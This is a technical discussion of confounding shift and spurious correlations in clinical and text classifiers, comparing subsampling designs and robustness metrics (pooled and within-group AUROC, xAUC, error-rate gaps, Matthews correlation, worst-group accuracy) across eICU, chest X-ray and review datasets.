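Testing: 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.175 + 0.20 × 0.075 = 0.28

Within either group, the AUROC is 0.75 in both training and testing, because there only G separates the records.

Now the model sees a proxy that matches Z 90% of the time instead of Z itself. When the proxy is 1, the probability of a positive label in training is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, a log-odds of 1.05. That is slightly less than the 1.10 from G, so the predicted label follows G and accuracy is 75% in both training and testing. The proxy still determines the order of records that have the same G, so the AUROC falls from 0.84 in training to 0.66 in testing.

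With a 95% accurate proxy, the probability is 0.77 and the contribution is 1.21. The prediction now follows the proxy, and accuracy drops from 77% to 23%. The switch occurs at a proxy accuracy of 91.7%, where the proxy and G count equally. The drop is this abrupt only because the evidence is a single yes-or-no result, and graded evidence would make it more gradual.

The same method gives results for a test set in which Z no longer predicts the label at all, as in the design for the X-ray data:

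| Inputs besides G | Accuracy: training | No correlation | Reversed | AUROC: training | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z itself | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 95% accurate proxy | 77% | 50% | 23% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 90% accurate proxy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Nothing | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the 90% proxy, a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model doesn't use the confounder. If the inputs contain no proxy, hiding Z removes the problem completely.

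### Selection rather than confounding

Landeiro and Culotta draw the confounder Z as influencing both the text and the label. Subsampling can make sex and pneumonia correlate in a set of X-rays by changing which X-rays are included, but it doesn't create any influence of sex on the image or the label.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways Y and Z can be associated without either causing the other. Under confounding, they share an unobserved cause. For example, book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and so write more positive reviews and also vote more reviews helpful. Under selection, Y and Z together determine which records enter the sample. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many while most romantic comedies do, then genre will correlate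 with rating in the data.

Subsampling by label Y and confounder Z is a form of selection. Z is a confounder in the subsampled data only in the loose sense that it correlates with X and Y. Landeiro and Culotta treat selection bias as a separate problem from their own, but they create their shifts by making each example's inclusion depend on Y and Z. Zhang and colleagues describe their procedure both as creating confounding and as inducing sampling bias, and the second description is more accurate.

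The direction of causation between X and Y determines whether the distinction matters. Suppose men in the earlier example became more likely to die at any given level of illness, perhaps because their treatment got worse. The share of men arriving with the severe finding would still be 10%, since the finding comes before the treatment. Subsampling to the same death rate would raise that share to 43%. A model would therefore get different data in the two cases, because a worse treatment leaves P(X|Z) unchanged, while subsampling changes it and preserves P(X|Y,Z).

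If the label causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms, this difference disappears. If a disease becomes more common among men but its symptoms stay the same, P(X|Y,Z) does not change, and subsampling does not change it either. Subsampled X-rays can therefore represent a real change in how common pneumonia is in each sex. In the eICU task, which is to predict a later death from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay, subsampling represents biased collection of records and is a poor model of a change in how well hospitals treat men.

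### When access to the confounder helps

Some recent work recommends giving a model more information about confounders, which seems to contradict the worked example. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, by Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), considers an unrecorded confounder whose distribution changes between training and testing. One of its examples is a study of a social services programme and children's cognitive ability. Families' socioeconomic status affects both, and the father's occupation and family income are proxies for it.

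Prashant and colleagues assume that P(X,Y|Z) stays the same and only P(Z) changes. This is the less harmful change described earlier, because P(Y|X,Z) also stays the same and a model that receives Z, or can infer it well, needs no correction.

The worked example behaves the same way if only P(Z) changes. Suppose the share of records with Z=1 rises from 50% to 90% while the prevalences stay at 80% and 20%. The model with Z is right 80% of the time in either population, and the model with only G is right 75% of the time, so Z adds five percentage points of accuracy here.

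*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates an outcome Y that rises with X within every environment, while a hidden confounder U has a different average in each. A regression of Y on X across all the environments finds that Y falls as X rises, an instance of Simpson's paradox. The slope reverses because the effect of X, β₁, is positive, but the omitted variable bias, β₂δ₁, is negative and larger in magnitude. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovers the positive slope. Adding a proxy for U further improves predictions in new environments, and a model that includes U itself predicts best.

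The disagreement is largely about what "shift" means. Reddy and colleagues use "stable confounding shift" for a change in P(U) that leaves P(X,Y|U), and therefore P(Y|U), unchanged. Landeiro and Culotta's confounding shift is instead a change in P(Y|Z). In Reddy and colleagues' setting, the regression coefficient β₂ is the same everywhere, so a model should learn it. Subsampling changes β₂ and can reverse its sign, so a model that has learned it will apply the wrong value in testing.

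Whether to include Z therefore depends on how stable its link with the label is likely to be. In the worked example, the accuracy of the model given Z equals the share of test records in which Z matches the label. That share is 80% in training. If it falls to 75%, the model is no more accurate than one using G alone, and if the link reverses completely, so that the share falls to 20%, the model is 55 points less accurate.

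Prashant and colleagues also require every value of the confounder in the test data to have occurred in training. The eICU design would fail this condition if the sampling regime itself were treated as a hidden confounder, with a different P(Y|Z) for each regime. The link between sex and death reverses only in the test region, so the model could not learn the reversed link from the training data.

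Real data support adding non-causal inputs less strongly than the simulation does. Reddy and colleagues compared three nested sets of inputs on benchmark datasets: probable causes of the label, a wider set of arguable causes, and everything available. In unseen environments, XGBoost, a decision-tree method, had average accuracies of 69.9%, 76.7% and 77.0% with the three sets, and a neural network had 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Most of the gain came from adding arguable causes, and adding the non-causal inputs made little difference.

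Their general theorem has a problem as well. It concerns mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. When X causes Y, they assume that conditioning on Y raises, or at least doesn't lower, the information that X gives about the environment E. They also assume that conditioning on X doesn't raise the information that Y gives about E. But the two changes are always equal:

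I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E) = I(Y;E|X) − I(Y;E)

Both assumptions can hold only in the special case where the changes are zero, and the paper's estimates don't support that case. Its estimate of I(Y;E|X) is 2.118 for whether a household receives food stamps, although a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information. The simulation and the argument about P(Y|X,Z) don't depend on this theorem.

Z can also help a model interpret other inputs. Normal haemoglobin levels are lower in women than in men, so the same reading can be normal for a woman and low for a man. The evidence term in the best predictor includes z for this reason, and subsampling leaves this use of Z intact. The worked example omits z from that term because G is equally informative in both groups. A model without Z may therefore lose this help in interpreting other inputs, along with the unstable offset. Backdoor adjustment tries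 to remove only the offset, by fitting a model with Z and then averaging its predictions over the values of Z.

### Predictions that would not change with Z

Veitch and colleagues define a stricter goal. Let X(z) be the inputs a record would have had if Z had been set to z and everything else left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

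For a hospital model, this would mean that a patient's predicted risk would have been the same if the patient had been of the other sex. Removing the sex column doesn't guarantee that, because the patient's height and weight would also have been different.

Nobody can observe both versions of a patient, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences of invariance that ordinary data can reveal. If the label causes the inputs, an invariant predictor must satisfy

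f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

That is, among records with the same label, predictions must be independent of Z. The same condition applies when the inputs cause the label and selection links Y with Z, if the association is "purely spurious". An association is purely spurious if, once Z is known, the part of X that Z doesn't affect contains all the information X has about Y. If the inputs cause the label and confounding links Y with Z, the condition is f(X) ⊥ Z, so predictions must be independent of Z overall.

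For subsampled data, it is easy to see why independence given Y protects a model. The average loss is

Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P(z | y) × E[ℓ(f(X), y) | y, z]

Subsampling doesn't affect the expectation at the end, because P(X|Y,Z) is fixed. If f(X) is independent of Z given Y, that expectation is the same for every z. The probabilities P(z|y) then add up to one and drop out, so the loss depends on the sampling only through P(Y). Landeiro and Culotta's design holds P(Y) fixed, so such a predictor's loss would not change. Zhang and colleagues let P(Y) vary, but the predictor's AUROC within a single environment would still be constant. In the worked example, the model with only G meets the independence condition, and the other three don't.

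A predictor can meet the condition without being counterfactually invariant. Suppose one input is a fair coin toss that is reversed whenever Z=1. A model that outputs this input is independent of Z and of Y, so it passes either test, yet changing Z would flip every prediction. Veitch and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of observational data, since a condition on distributions can't guarantee that the prediction for each individual record would stay the same if Z changed.

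When P(Y) is fixed and the causal relations stay the same, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant predictor in the new data, under conditions similar to those above. (The confounded case also requires the effects of the inputs and the confounder on the label to be additive.) But a predictor that isn't invariant may do better in every environment, because an invariant predictor can't use any part of X that Z influences, such as the haemoglobin reading, even if that part also affects the label in every environment. Veitch and colleagues show that the invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance, but they show this only for cases where the association is purely spurious and each value of Z occurs with more than one label.

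Veitch and colleagues compare selection with confounding in experiments on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one task, a language model predicts from a review whether the product has a "Clothing" tag, and Z is whether the review gave a low or a high star rating. The product influences the text, so the label comes before the text. To simulate selection, they subsampled the reviews until the tag matched the rating in 30% of the training records. In the other task, the label is whether readers found the review helpful, which depends on the text. To simulate confounding, they changed the labels by setting different thresholds of helpful votes for low-rated and high-rated reviews.

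Models trained in the ordinary way relied on the star rating in both tasks, and their accuracy fell sharply as the correlation in the test data reversed. In the helpfulness task, accuracy was worse than chance when the label matched the rating 80% of the time. Penalizing violations of the matching independence condition made the models more robust but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. In the tag task, requiring overall independence from Z, which was the wrong condition, made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. A researcher who subsamples data where the label comes first should therefore test for independence given Y, even if the paper describing the sampler calls the shift confounding.

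### Does DeconDTN's causal graph match its sampler?

Tan and colleagues adopt independence given Y as the training goal for their DeconDTN toolkit. They define provenance shift on the graph X ← Z → Y, in which the source of a record causes both its text and its label. From this they derive a decomposition for the parts of the input that the label doesn't affect, here written s:

P(Y | s) = Σ_z P(Y | z) × P(z | s)

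The proxy formula from earlier in the section separates two things a model needs to exploit a source. The model must be able to infer the source from the text, P(z|s), and the source must predict the label, P(Y|z). Their sampler holds P(Z) fixed, so P(z|s) is the same in training and testing, and the change in P(Y|s) comes entirely from P(Y|Z). The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues use also changes P(Z), so both factors change.

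The formula is correct for proxies but not for genuine evidence. In Tan and colleagues' graph, however, no arrow connects X with Y, so the whole text is a proxy. A clinical note describing cocaine use would be informative about drug abuse only by revealing which hospital wrote it. For their robustness result, Tan and colleagues fix this by adding a causal link between X and Y, in one direction or the other.

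The arrow from Z to Y is harder to reconcile with the sampler. When the text causes the label, their result requires that changing a record's source would not change its label, but an arrow from source to label normally means that it would. Subsampling satisfies the requirement because dropping some records doesn't alter the labels of the rest. The result therefore fits the sampler better than it fits the graph. Tan and colleagues note that if an unobserved common cause links Y with Z, and the inputs cause the label, the goal should be overall independence from Z, but they leave that case for future work.

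The substance-abuse example is also a case of selection, since its notes were chosen deliberately. Another example fits the graph more closely, in which a hospital opens a wing for intensive care planning and discussions of patients' goals of care become more common there.

The mismatch does little harm for tasks like these because the label comes before the text. A doctor has the discussion and then writes the note, so subsampling and a real change at the source can produce the same data. But two of the toolkit's datasets, both from MIMIC, use the text of clinical records to predict death, which comes after the text. A model that performs well under the subsampled shift could still fail on these tasks if one hospital's patients became more likely to die at the same level of illness.

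## How reliance on the confounder is measured

A measure of reliance on the confounder Z has to separate reliance from performance, because a model can do badly in a new environment without using Z, or do well while depending heavily on it. Subsampling leaves P(X|Y,Z) unchanged, so within each of the four combinations of label and confounder, a given model's scores have the same distribution however strongly Y and Z are correlated in the test data. Only the proportions of the four combinations change. Accuracy, pooled AUROC and the Matthews correlation depend on those proportions, so they can change even if the model scores every record as before.

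### Test scores and oracles

The simplest approach is to compare a model's AUROC or accuracy in the test environment with an oracle's. Zhang and colleagues call the oracles' performance an "informal upper bound" for the methods they test. The bound is informal because an oracle trained on the test environment also learns the correlation that holds there.

In the worked example with the reversed test set, such an oracle would reach 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.88. A model that uses only the genuine evidence G gets 75% and 0.75, so its AUROC is 0.13 below the supposed ceiling even though it ignores Z.

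The hospital data show the same effect. In the eICU test region, the AUROC of the test-only oracle rises from 0.852 on the original data to 0.886 after subsampling, although the oracle is trained on fewer patients and isn't given their sex. In PadChest, where the subsampled labels are unrelated to sex, the oracle's AUROC stays almost the same, at 0.841 and 0.840.

The second oracle has a different problem because it trains on all environments pooled. By the record counts calculated earlier, about 23.5% of the men and 13.8% of the women in the pooled eICU data die, so a man's odds of death are nearly twice a woman's. In the test region, a man's odds are one ninth of a woman's. Unless this oracle can distinguish the regions, it also learns a sex offset that has the wrong sign for the test region.

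Zhang and colleagues add a cleaner reference for the designs that alter records, an ERM model trained and tested on the original data. Subsampling has no exact equivalent because it changes which patients are in the test set. The closest substitute is the control suggested earlier, a model trained on a sample of the same size without the added correlation.

### Pooled and within-group AUROC

AUROC compares every positive record with every negative one. Some of these pairs come from the same group and others from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define the xAUC as the probability that a random positive from one group outranks a random negative from another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), which concerns label bias in clinical data, writes out how the parts add up. For groups a and b,

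AUROC = p₁(a)p₀(a) × AUC(a) + p₁(b)p₀(b) × AUC(b) + p₁(a)p₀(b) × xAUC(a,b) + p₁(b)p₀(a) × xAUC(b,a)

Here p₁(a) is the fraction of positives that belong to group a, and p₀(a) is the fraction of negatives that do. AUC(a) is the AUROC within group a, and xAUC(a,b) is the AUROC computed on positives from a and negatives from b.

In the worked example, the model given Z has an AUROC of 0.75 within each group. It ranks every record with Z=1 above every record with Z=0, so one xAUC is 1 and the other is 0. In training, 64% of the positive-negative pairs have a positive with Z=1 and a negative with Z=0, which the model always ranks correctly. In the reversed test set, 64% have a positive with Z=0 and a negative with Z=1, which it always ranks incorrectly. The pooled AUROC therefore falls from 0.88 to 0.28, although the two within-group AUROCs and the two xAUCs are unchanged.

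The subsampled eICU test region has a similar imbalance. About 46% of its pairs compare a woman who died with a man who survived. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 within each sex would have a pooled AUROC of 0.47 if it predicted a higher risk of death for every man than for every woman. A model with no sex offset and almost no ability to recognize dying patients could get the same score. Only the within-group AUROC shows whether to change the model's offset or give it better evidence.

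Pooling can also make a model look better than it is. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals had a pooled AUROC of 0.931, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. By the hospitals' published counts, in about 73% of the pairs the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the image without it comes from the NIH. If a model had the same AUROC within each hospital and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, its pooled AUROC would be about 0.93.

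Within-group AUROC alone isn't enough because an offset between the groups doesn't change it. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah make the related point in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) that comparing AUROC between groups can mislead because it ignores how positives in one group rank against negatives in another. The difference between the two xAUCs does detect the offset. In the worked example it is 1 for the model given Z and 0 for the model with only G, and it doesn't depend on the proportions of the cells.

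The separation is less clean in the hidden condition. A model that infers Z from a proxy sometimes gets it wrong and gives a record the other group's offset, which adds noise within each group. With the 95% accurate proxy, the within-group AUROC in the worked example falls from 0.75 to 0.73.

### Gaps in error rates

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that a model labels positive, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of negatives it labels negative. Zhang and colleagues subtract the women's rates from the men's to get a TPR gap and a TNR gap. If both gaps are zero, the predicted label is independent of sex given the true label, which is the condition for robustness to subsampling. At a fixed threshold, the gaps don't depend on the proportions of the cells.

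*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, screens for a similar kind of reliance. It takes training examples that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it, and counts how often the model predicts the associated label. A statistical test compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent. A higher rate with the cue present suggests reliance, but something else in those examples could be responsible, so the method then tests the cue with counterfactual examples.

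Error-rate gaps depend on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues choose the threshold that gives each model its highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Models are therefore compared at different thresholds, and a single threshold can show no gap even when a model relies on the confounder. In the worked example, the model with the 90% accurate proxy has no gap at the ordinary threshold of zero log-odds, because its predictions there depend only on G. At a threshold of 1, it labels a record positive only when both G and the proxy are positive, so its TPR is 67.5% where Z=1 and 7.5% where Z=0.

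A gap of zero doesn't make a model useful either. Zhang and colleagues note that a random classifier is perfectly fair by these measures. A gap also doesn't always come from the learned correlation, since the genuine signs of illness may be easier to detect in one sex.

### The Matthews correlation and its baseline

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two binary variables. Zhang and colleagues calculate it between the predicted label and sex, as a rough measure of how close a classifier is to a predictor of sex. If q_M and q_F are the shares of men and women predicted positive, q is the overall share and m is the proportion of men, the coefficient is

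(q_M − q_F) × √[m(1 − m) / (q(1 − q))]

Zero may look like the ideal value, but it is so only if sex and the label are unrelated in the test data. In the subsampled eICU test region, 82.8% of patients are men, and the death rate is 10% for men and 50% for women. A perfect classifier would predict death for exactly those shares, or 16.9% of patients overall. Its coefficient would be

(0.1 − 0.5) × √(0.1424 / 0.1403) ≈ −0.40

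An imperfect classifier can also have a negative coefficient while satisfying independence given the label. If it correctly predicts 60% of deaths and wrongly predicts death for 10% of survivors, with the same rates for both sexes, its coefficient is about −0.19.

A coefficient of zero in this region can therefore indicate reliance on sex. Suppose a model correctly predicts death for 60% of the women who die and wrongly predicts it for 10% of those who survive, while the corresponding rates for men are 80% and 30%. It predicts death for 35% of each sex, so the coefficient is zero. Yet it predicts death at a rate 20 percentage points higher for men than for women with the same outcome. ERM shows roughly this pattern in the hidden condition, with a coefficient of −0.02 and a TPR gap of 0.25. In PadChest, however, zero is the right baseline.

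### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. If the groups are the four combinations of label and confounder Z, a model that relies on Z has very low accuracy in the two where Z doesn't match the label. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn to choose a tool based on an irrelevant cue, defines groups this way and measures reliance as the worst group's error minus the average error.

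Subtracting the average error from the worst-cell error makes the result depend on the cell proportions again. In the worked example, the model given Z has 100% error in its worst cells. Its average error is 20% in the training set and 80% in the reversed test set, so the difference falls from 80 points to 20 even though the model is the same. *Spurious Tool Use* also has a more direct test, which adds the cue to a maths question and checks whether the agent wrongly uses the search tool. When the model is shown the confounder, a researcher could likewise change only the recorded sex, though this would not reveal reliance on height or weight.

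Low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than reliance on the confounder. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows, for a simplified model of the data, that worst-group error depends both on how much a classifier uses the spurious feature and on how well it uses the genuine ones. For example, a classifier that guesses at random gets 50% in every cell without relying on any feature.

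Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. Tan and colleagues found that it changed almost linearly with log α in the test data, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on three datasets. If the groups were the four cells, a given model's worst-group accuracy should change with α only through sampling noise. The trend makes more sense if the groups are the sources alone. Accuracy within a source is the TPR times the prevalence plus the TNR times the share of negatives, so it is linear in prevalence and nearly linear in log α over the range they tested. Much of the good fit would then follow from the sampling design.

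Grouping by source can also hide a shortcut. In the worked example, the model given Z is 80% accurate at each source on data like the training set, compared with 75% for the model given only G, but its accuracy in the worst cell is 0%. This may help explain why Tan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on such data did not predict worst-group accuracy under shift.

The table gives these measures for the worked example's four models on the reversed test set. Each difference is the value for Z=1 minus the value for Z=0.

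| Inputs besides G | Pooled AUROC | Within-group AUROC | xAUC difference | TPR gap | Matthews correlation with Z | Worst-cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z itself | 0.28 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 95% accurate proxy | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 90% accurate proxy | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 75% |
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 75% |

The xAUC difference uses the scores themselves, so it can distinguish the model with the 90% proxy from the one that has no information about Z, which the last three columns can't do at the ordinary threshold.

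### Curves over many shifts

When Landeiro and Culotta plot accuracy against δ, the training correlation minus the test correlation, a flat curve means that accuracy doesn't depend on the shift, and a curve that drops at both ends means that it does. (Their text describes δ = −0.6 as a case where the training correlation is much higher, but by their own definition it is lower.)

Very different situations can have the same δ. Training at a correlation of 0.8 and testing at 0 gives δ = 0.8, as does training at 0 and testing at −0.8. In the worked example with Z shown, accuracy is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second, where the model had no correlation to learn. A model that relies on Z may improve under a shift if the correlation gets stronger, such as from 0.4 in training to 0.8 in testing (δ = −0.4). Each point on the curve averages over all combinations of training and test bias with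 the same δ, and the number of combinations varies. With biases in steps of 0.1 and balanced data, nine combinations have δ = 0, but only one has δ = 1.6.

Landeiro and Culotta also measure robustness as 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the F1 score across shifts. A classifier that labels every record positive has the same F1 score at every shift, because P(Y) is fixed, so its robustness by this measure is infinite. They therefore choose models by the mean F1 score as well as σ.

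Ding and colleagues fit a straight line to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as a function of log α in the test data. A slope of zero means performance doesn't change with the shift. For one set of text representations the slope was −0.035, so the AUPRC fell by 0.035 for each unit increase in log α. The slope depends on the base of the logarithm, and is 2.3 times as large for base 10 as for the natural log.

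Like σ, the slope does not measure how well a model performs overall. Ding and colleagues found that simple word-presence features often had the flattest slopes after adjustment but typically had a lower AUPRC than representations from large language models. A slope can also arise without any learned correlation. If positive notes are easier to recognize at one hospital, performance improves whenever more of the positives come from that hospital.

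Training with the correlation in each direction helps distinguish these explanations. Reversing the training correlation should change the sign of a slope caused by the learned correlation, but not of one caused by easier notes. When Ding and colleagues changed the training value of α from 0.33 to 3, the slopes went from negative to mostly positive, which points to the learned correlation. Tan and colleagues trained in only one direction but recommend testing both.

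A single combination of training and test data can't show any of this. In the worked example, the model given Z and the one given only G would be equally accurate on a test set in which Z matched the label in 75% of records. A curve also shows how much accuracy is lost in making a model robust. On Landeiro and Culotta's Twitter data, a strongly adjusted classifier was at most about 2 points less accurate than the others when there was no shift, but about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression at the extremes.

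When half the records are positive and half have Z=1, a given model's accuracy is a linear function of the test bias, so two well-separated test points determine the line and further points mainly reduce noise. Varying the training correlation can reveal more, because each strength produces a different model. In the worked example, where the training prevalences are 80% and 20%, the prediction of the model given Z matches Z whenever G and Z disagree. With prevalences of 70% and 30%, its prediction matches G instead, and it is 75% accurate at every test bias.

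## The 2021 hospital experiments with the confounder shown and hidden

In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested only one combination of training and test correlation for each of two medical tasks, so their results don't show how performance changes as the correlations vary. They instead varied whether the model receives the patient's sex, which of eight methods they used to train it, and which data they used to choose between candidate models.

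### Data, models and selection

The first task is to predict whether an intensive-care patient in the eICU database will die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of the stay. Of the 30,680 patients, 11.48% died. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who died within the 48 hours, anyone under 18 or over 89, and all repeat stays. They trained on the Midwest, the West and the Northeast and tested on the South, whose population looked the most distinct. For example, 20.8% of patients in the South are African American, against 8.3% in the Midwest and under 3% in both the West and the Northeast.

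The inputs are 14 hourly series, such as heart rate, blood pressure and coma scores, plus four fixed features: age, height, weight and admission diagnosis. The shown condition adds sex as a fifth fixed feature. The model is a recurrent neural network that reads the series hour by hour and receives the fixed features again at every step.

The second task is to predict whether a frontal chest X-ray has a pneumonia label. The training environments are MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The test environment is PadChest, the only one of the four collections from outside the United States. Earlier work had found it hard to transfer models to PadChest. The network is a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper doesn't explain how the network receives sex as an input in the shown condition. This would be useful to know because one binary input can easily have little effect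 on the predictions when the network also receives a whole image.

The researchers compared ERM with seven other training methods:

- GroupDRO minimizes the loss in whichever training environment currently has the highest.
- IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment.
- VREx adds a penalty on the variance of the loss across environments.
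- RVP does the same with the standard deviation.
- IGA looks for a representation that makes the label independent of the environment.
- CORAL aligns the mean and covariance of the network's internal representations across environments.
- MLDG rehearses the problem, by updating the model on some training environments so that it also improves on others.

All seven use the environment each record came from. None of them uses any information about which variable is the confounder.

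For each method, Zhang and colleagues drew ten random settings of the learning rate and the method's own parameters, each with a new data split and initialization, and kept the model with the best AUROC. They made this selection both on held-out data from the training environments and, separately, on a validation environment (the hospitals with no recorded region, or Chest-Xray8) where the correlation lies between its training and test values. They repeated the whole procedure five times. The figures below are means over the five repeats, with standard deviations where they matter, and are for models selected on held-out training-environment data unless noted otherwise.

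### Scores before any subsampling

On the unmodified eICU data, ERM had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South without training on any Southern patients. The oracle trained only on the South scored lower, at 0.852, probably because it had fewer training patients, and the oracle trained on all regions scored 0.878. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South is likely not out of distribution, and that it would be unfair to judge domain generalization methods by their results there. *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care* (2022) addressed the same problem, also with eICU, and proposed a way to identify environments that are out of distribution.

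Because there was no natural drop before subsampling, any performance ERM loses afterwards comes from the sampling, either from the correlation itself or from side effects such as the smaller training set.

On the X-rays, by contrast, there was a gap before any records were dropped. ERM scored 0.718 on PadChest, 0.123 below the 0.841 of the oracle trained there. The gap was smaller, at 0.862 against 0.894, for a network that predicted eight diagnoses at once, with its score averaged over all eight. The pneumonia results are also noisy. ERM's standard deviation across repeats was 0.053, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods means little.

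### Scores with sex hidden and shown

After subsampling, the correlation between sex and the label reverses in the eICU test region and disappears in PadChest.

| Task | Sex | ERM AUROC | Test-only oracle | Pooled oracle | ERM TPR gap | ERM TNR gap | ERM Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Hidden | 0.766 ± 0.013 | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.249 | −0.100 | −0.023 |
| eICU | Shown | 0.652 ± 0.010 | 0.896 | 0.826 | 0.530 | −0.136 | 0.104 |
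| X-rays | Hidden | 0.640 ± 0.032 | 0.840 | 0.811 | 0.310 | −0.135 | 0.246 |
| X-rays | Shown | 0.669 ± 0.043 | 0.844 | 0.817 | 0.365 | −0.168 | 0.281 |

Zhang and colleagues write that observing the subsampled feature "reduces generalization performance" and makes models less fair. The eICU evidence is very strong. ERM loses another 0.114 when sex is included as an input, about 15 times the standard error of that difference. All eight methods do worse when sex is included, under both ways of selecting models, and the average loss over those 16 comparisons is 0.10.

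The statement doesn't hold for the X-rays, where giving the model the patient's sex made no clear difference to performance or fairness. ERM scores 0.029 higher with sex than without it, but that is only 1.2 standard errors. Scores are higher in the shown condition in seven of the 16 comparisons and in the hidden condition in nine, with an average difference of 0.002. The TPR gap is larger in the shown condition in ten of the 16 comparisons, but in only three of eight under selection by validation environment.

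All four of ERM's Matthews correlations indicate reliance on sex when compared with the baselines worked out earlier, which are zero for PadChest and about −0.40 for the subsampled South. In eICU, the correlation is further from the baseline when the confounder is shown. The oracle trained on PadChest has a correlation of 0.03, close to its baseline.

Combining the eICU figures shows whom the model fails. Write FPR for the false positive rate, 1 − TNR, and use the targets for the South, where 10% of the men and 50% of the women die. The share of men predicted to die minus the share of women is

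0.1 × TPR_M + 0.9 × FPR_M − 0.5 × TPR_F − 0.5 × FPR_F

In the shown condition the men's TPR is 0.530 above the women's and their FPR is 0.136 above. Substituting these gives

0.175 − 0.4 × (TPR_F − FPR_F)

A Matthews correlation of 0.104 requires this difference to be between about 0.10 and 0.14, assuming that the model predicts death for 15% to 50% of all patients. The model then predicts death only 9 to 19 percentage points more often for women who die than for women who survive. In the hidden condition, the same calculation gives about 35 points. For men, the gap is around 50 points in the hidden condition and 49 to 59 in the shown one. At the chosen threshold, showing the model the recorded sex greatly reduces its ability to identify the women who will die, who account for half of the deaths in the test set.

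### Can the models infer sex anyway?

The results probably differ between the tasks because an X-ray reveals the patient's sex, so hiding it from the model changes nothing, while the eICU inputs reveal it only partly, mainly through height and weight.

The first half is well supported. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* reports a network that identified sex from chest X-rays with an AUROC above 0.99, after training and testing on 66,643 images of 47,060 people. These people were healthy adults with an average age of 39, so a network might do less well on the sick and often elderly patients in the hospital collections. The network in the paper was also trained to identify sex, whereas a pneumonia model learns to do this only if it lowers its loss.

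The subsampled X-ray models seem to have picked up patients' sex even when it was hidden from them. Without the recorded sex, ERM correctly identified pneumonia in men 31.0 percentage points more often than in women. The oracle trained on PadChest had a gap of only 2 points, so the larger gap isn't because pneumonia is easier to see in PadChest's men. ERM's gap without the recorded sex was 85% of its 36.5-point gap with it.

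In eICU, the gap with sex hidden is 47% of the gap with sex shown (0.249 against 0.530). The test-only oracle provides an independent check because it learned the opposite correlation from different patients. Its gap was −0.179 with sex hidden and −0.369 with sex shown, a ratio of 49%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurately the remaining eICU inputs predict sex, so these ratios are the best available indication that the inputs partly reveal it. Admission diagnosis may contribute along with height and weight, since some conditions are more common in one sex.

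A rough calculation suggests that sex could have affected the X-ray models' AUROC enough for hiding it to help, even though these models had a weaker correlation to learn and it disappeared in testing instead of reversing. This counts against those two differences as a rival explanation of the results. The calculation assumes a model that ranks patients of the same sex exactly as well as before subsampling, but has also learned the full offset between men and women in the pooled training data.

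For eICU, the AUROC within each sex would be 0.879 and the offset +3.5 in log-odds. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, the model would rank a woman who died above a man who survived only 37% of the time. These pairs make up 46% of the test pairs. Another 49% are between patients of the same sex, and the remaining 5% pair a man who died with a woman who survived, which the model nearly always gets right. The pooled AUROC would be

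0.49 × 0.879 + 0.46 × 0.37 + 0.05 × 0.996 = 0.65

The published score in the shown condition is 0.652.

For the X-rays, the record counts calculated earlier imply that about 16.3% of the pooled training images of men are positive and 2.4% of those of women, an offset of +2.1. Starting from 0.718 within each sex, the result is

0.50 × 0.718 + 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.11 = 0.63

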